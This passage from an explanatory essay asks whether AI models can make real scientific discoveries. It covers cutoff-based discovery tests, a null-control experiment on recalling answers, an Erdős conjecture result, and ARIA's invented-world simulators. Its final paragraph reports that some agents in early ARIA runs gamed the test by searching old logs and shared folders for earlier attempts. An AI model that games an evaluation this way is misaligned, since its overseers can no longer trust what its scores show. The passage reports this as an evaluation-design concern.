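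Uzunoglu and colleagues tested the theory by training models to propose chemical formulas with given properties and changes to DNA with given effects. They counted a proposal as a discovery only if it exactly matched a result that had appeared after the model's cutoff date. Models trained on data with more facts that appeared only once made more discoveries in both fields. The variety of the training data did not explain the difference.

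These models did more than repeat answers from their training text. But proposing a compound that resembles known ones may require only good interpolation, so a critic who expects models to learn only narrow rules could also have predicted the result.

A smaller experiment in *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tested whether a model can judge a new idea or only remember which idea won. In three historical cases and two invented ones, an open OpenAI model with 20 billion weights had to pick which of two explanations reinterpreted existing knowledge (for example, Einstein's relativity rather than Lorentz's theory of the aether). The model was right in 87 percent of trials when it saw the real terms, but in only 48 percent when meaningless names replaced them, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

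*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* concludes that the model behaved as if it was recalling the answers. This is plausible for the historical cases, but replacing the terms also lowered the model's score on the invented cases, from 83 to 25 percent. It can't have remembered how those turned out, so meaningful terms must have helped in some other way too. On relativity, it was right every time even with the names replaced. The experiment had only five cases, so its design is more useful than its results.

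The disproof of Erdős's conjecture is a stronger example of an answer that no training text contained. 张 reports that Sendhil Mullainathan, a computer scientist who worked on the study of planetary orbits, called it a real conceptual advance. He said the AI had introduced some small new abstractions instead of just searching by brute force. He also thought it had combined ideas already in the mathematical literature, rather than leaping to a new theory as Einstein did.

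### Invented worlds

Researchers can keep historical knowledge from leaking into a test by inventing a world with its own laws. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) recommends this alongside tests with historical cutoffs. If AI systems found simple laws in invented worlds but made no comparable advances in real physics, the obstacle might be that the remaining laws are too complicated or too hard to test, rather than that the systems lack the ability.

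The British research agency ARIA has started to run such tests. Its *Stress-testing AI Scientists in parallel universes* (2026) examines whether models can infer new rules or only simple variations on what they have already seen. A hidden simulator determines what happens in each world, and the model must discover the rules by experiment before submitting an answer. In one set of worlds, ARIA reports the best of each model's three runs. In another, it uses 50 attempts per model to show how much the results vary and how the model fails.

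Answers can leak here too. In early runs, ARIA found that some agents searched old logs and shared folders for previous attempts instead of working out the rules from new experiments. A score from such a run would measure how well the agent searched a computer, not whether it had discovered how the world worked.
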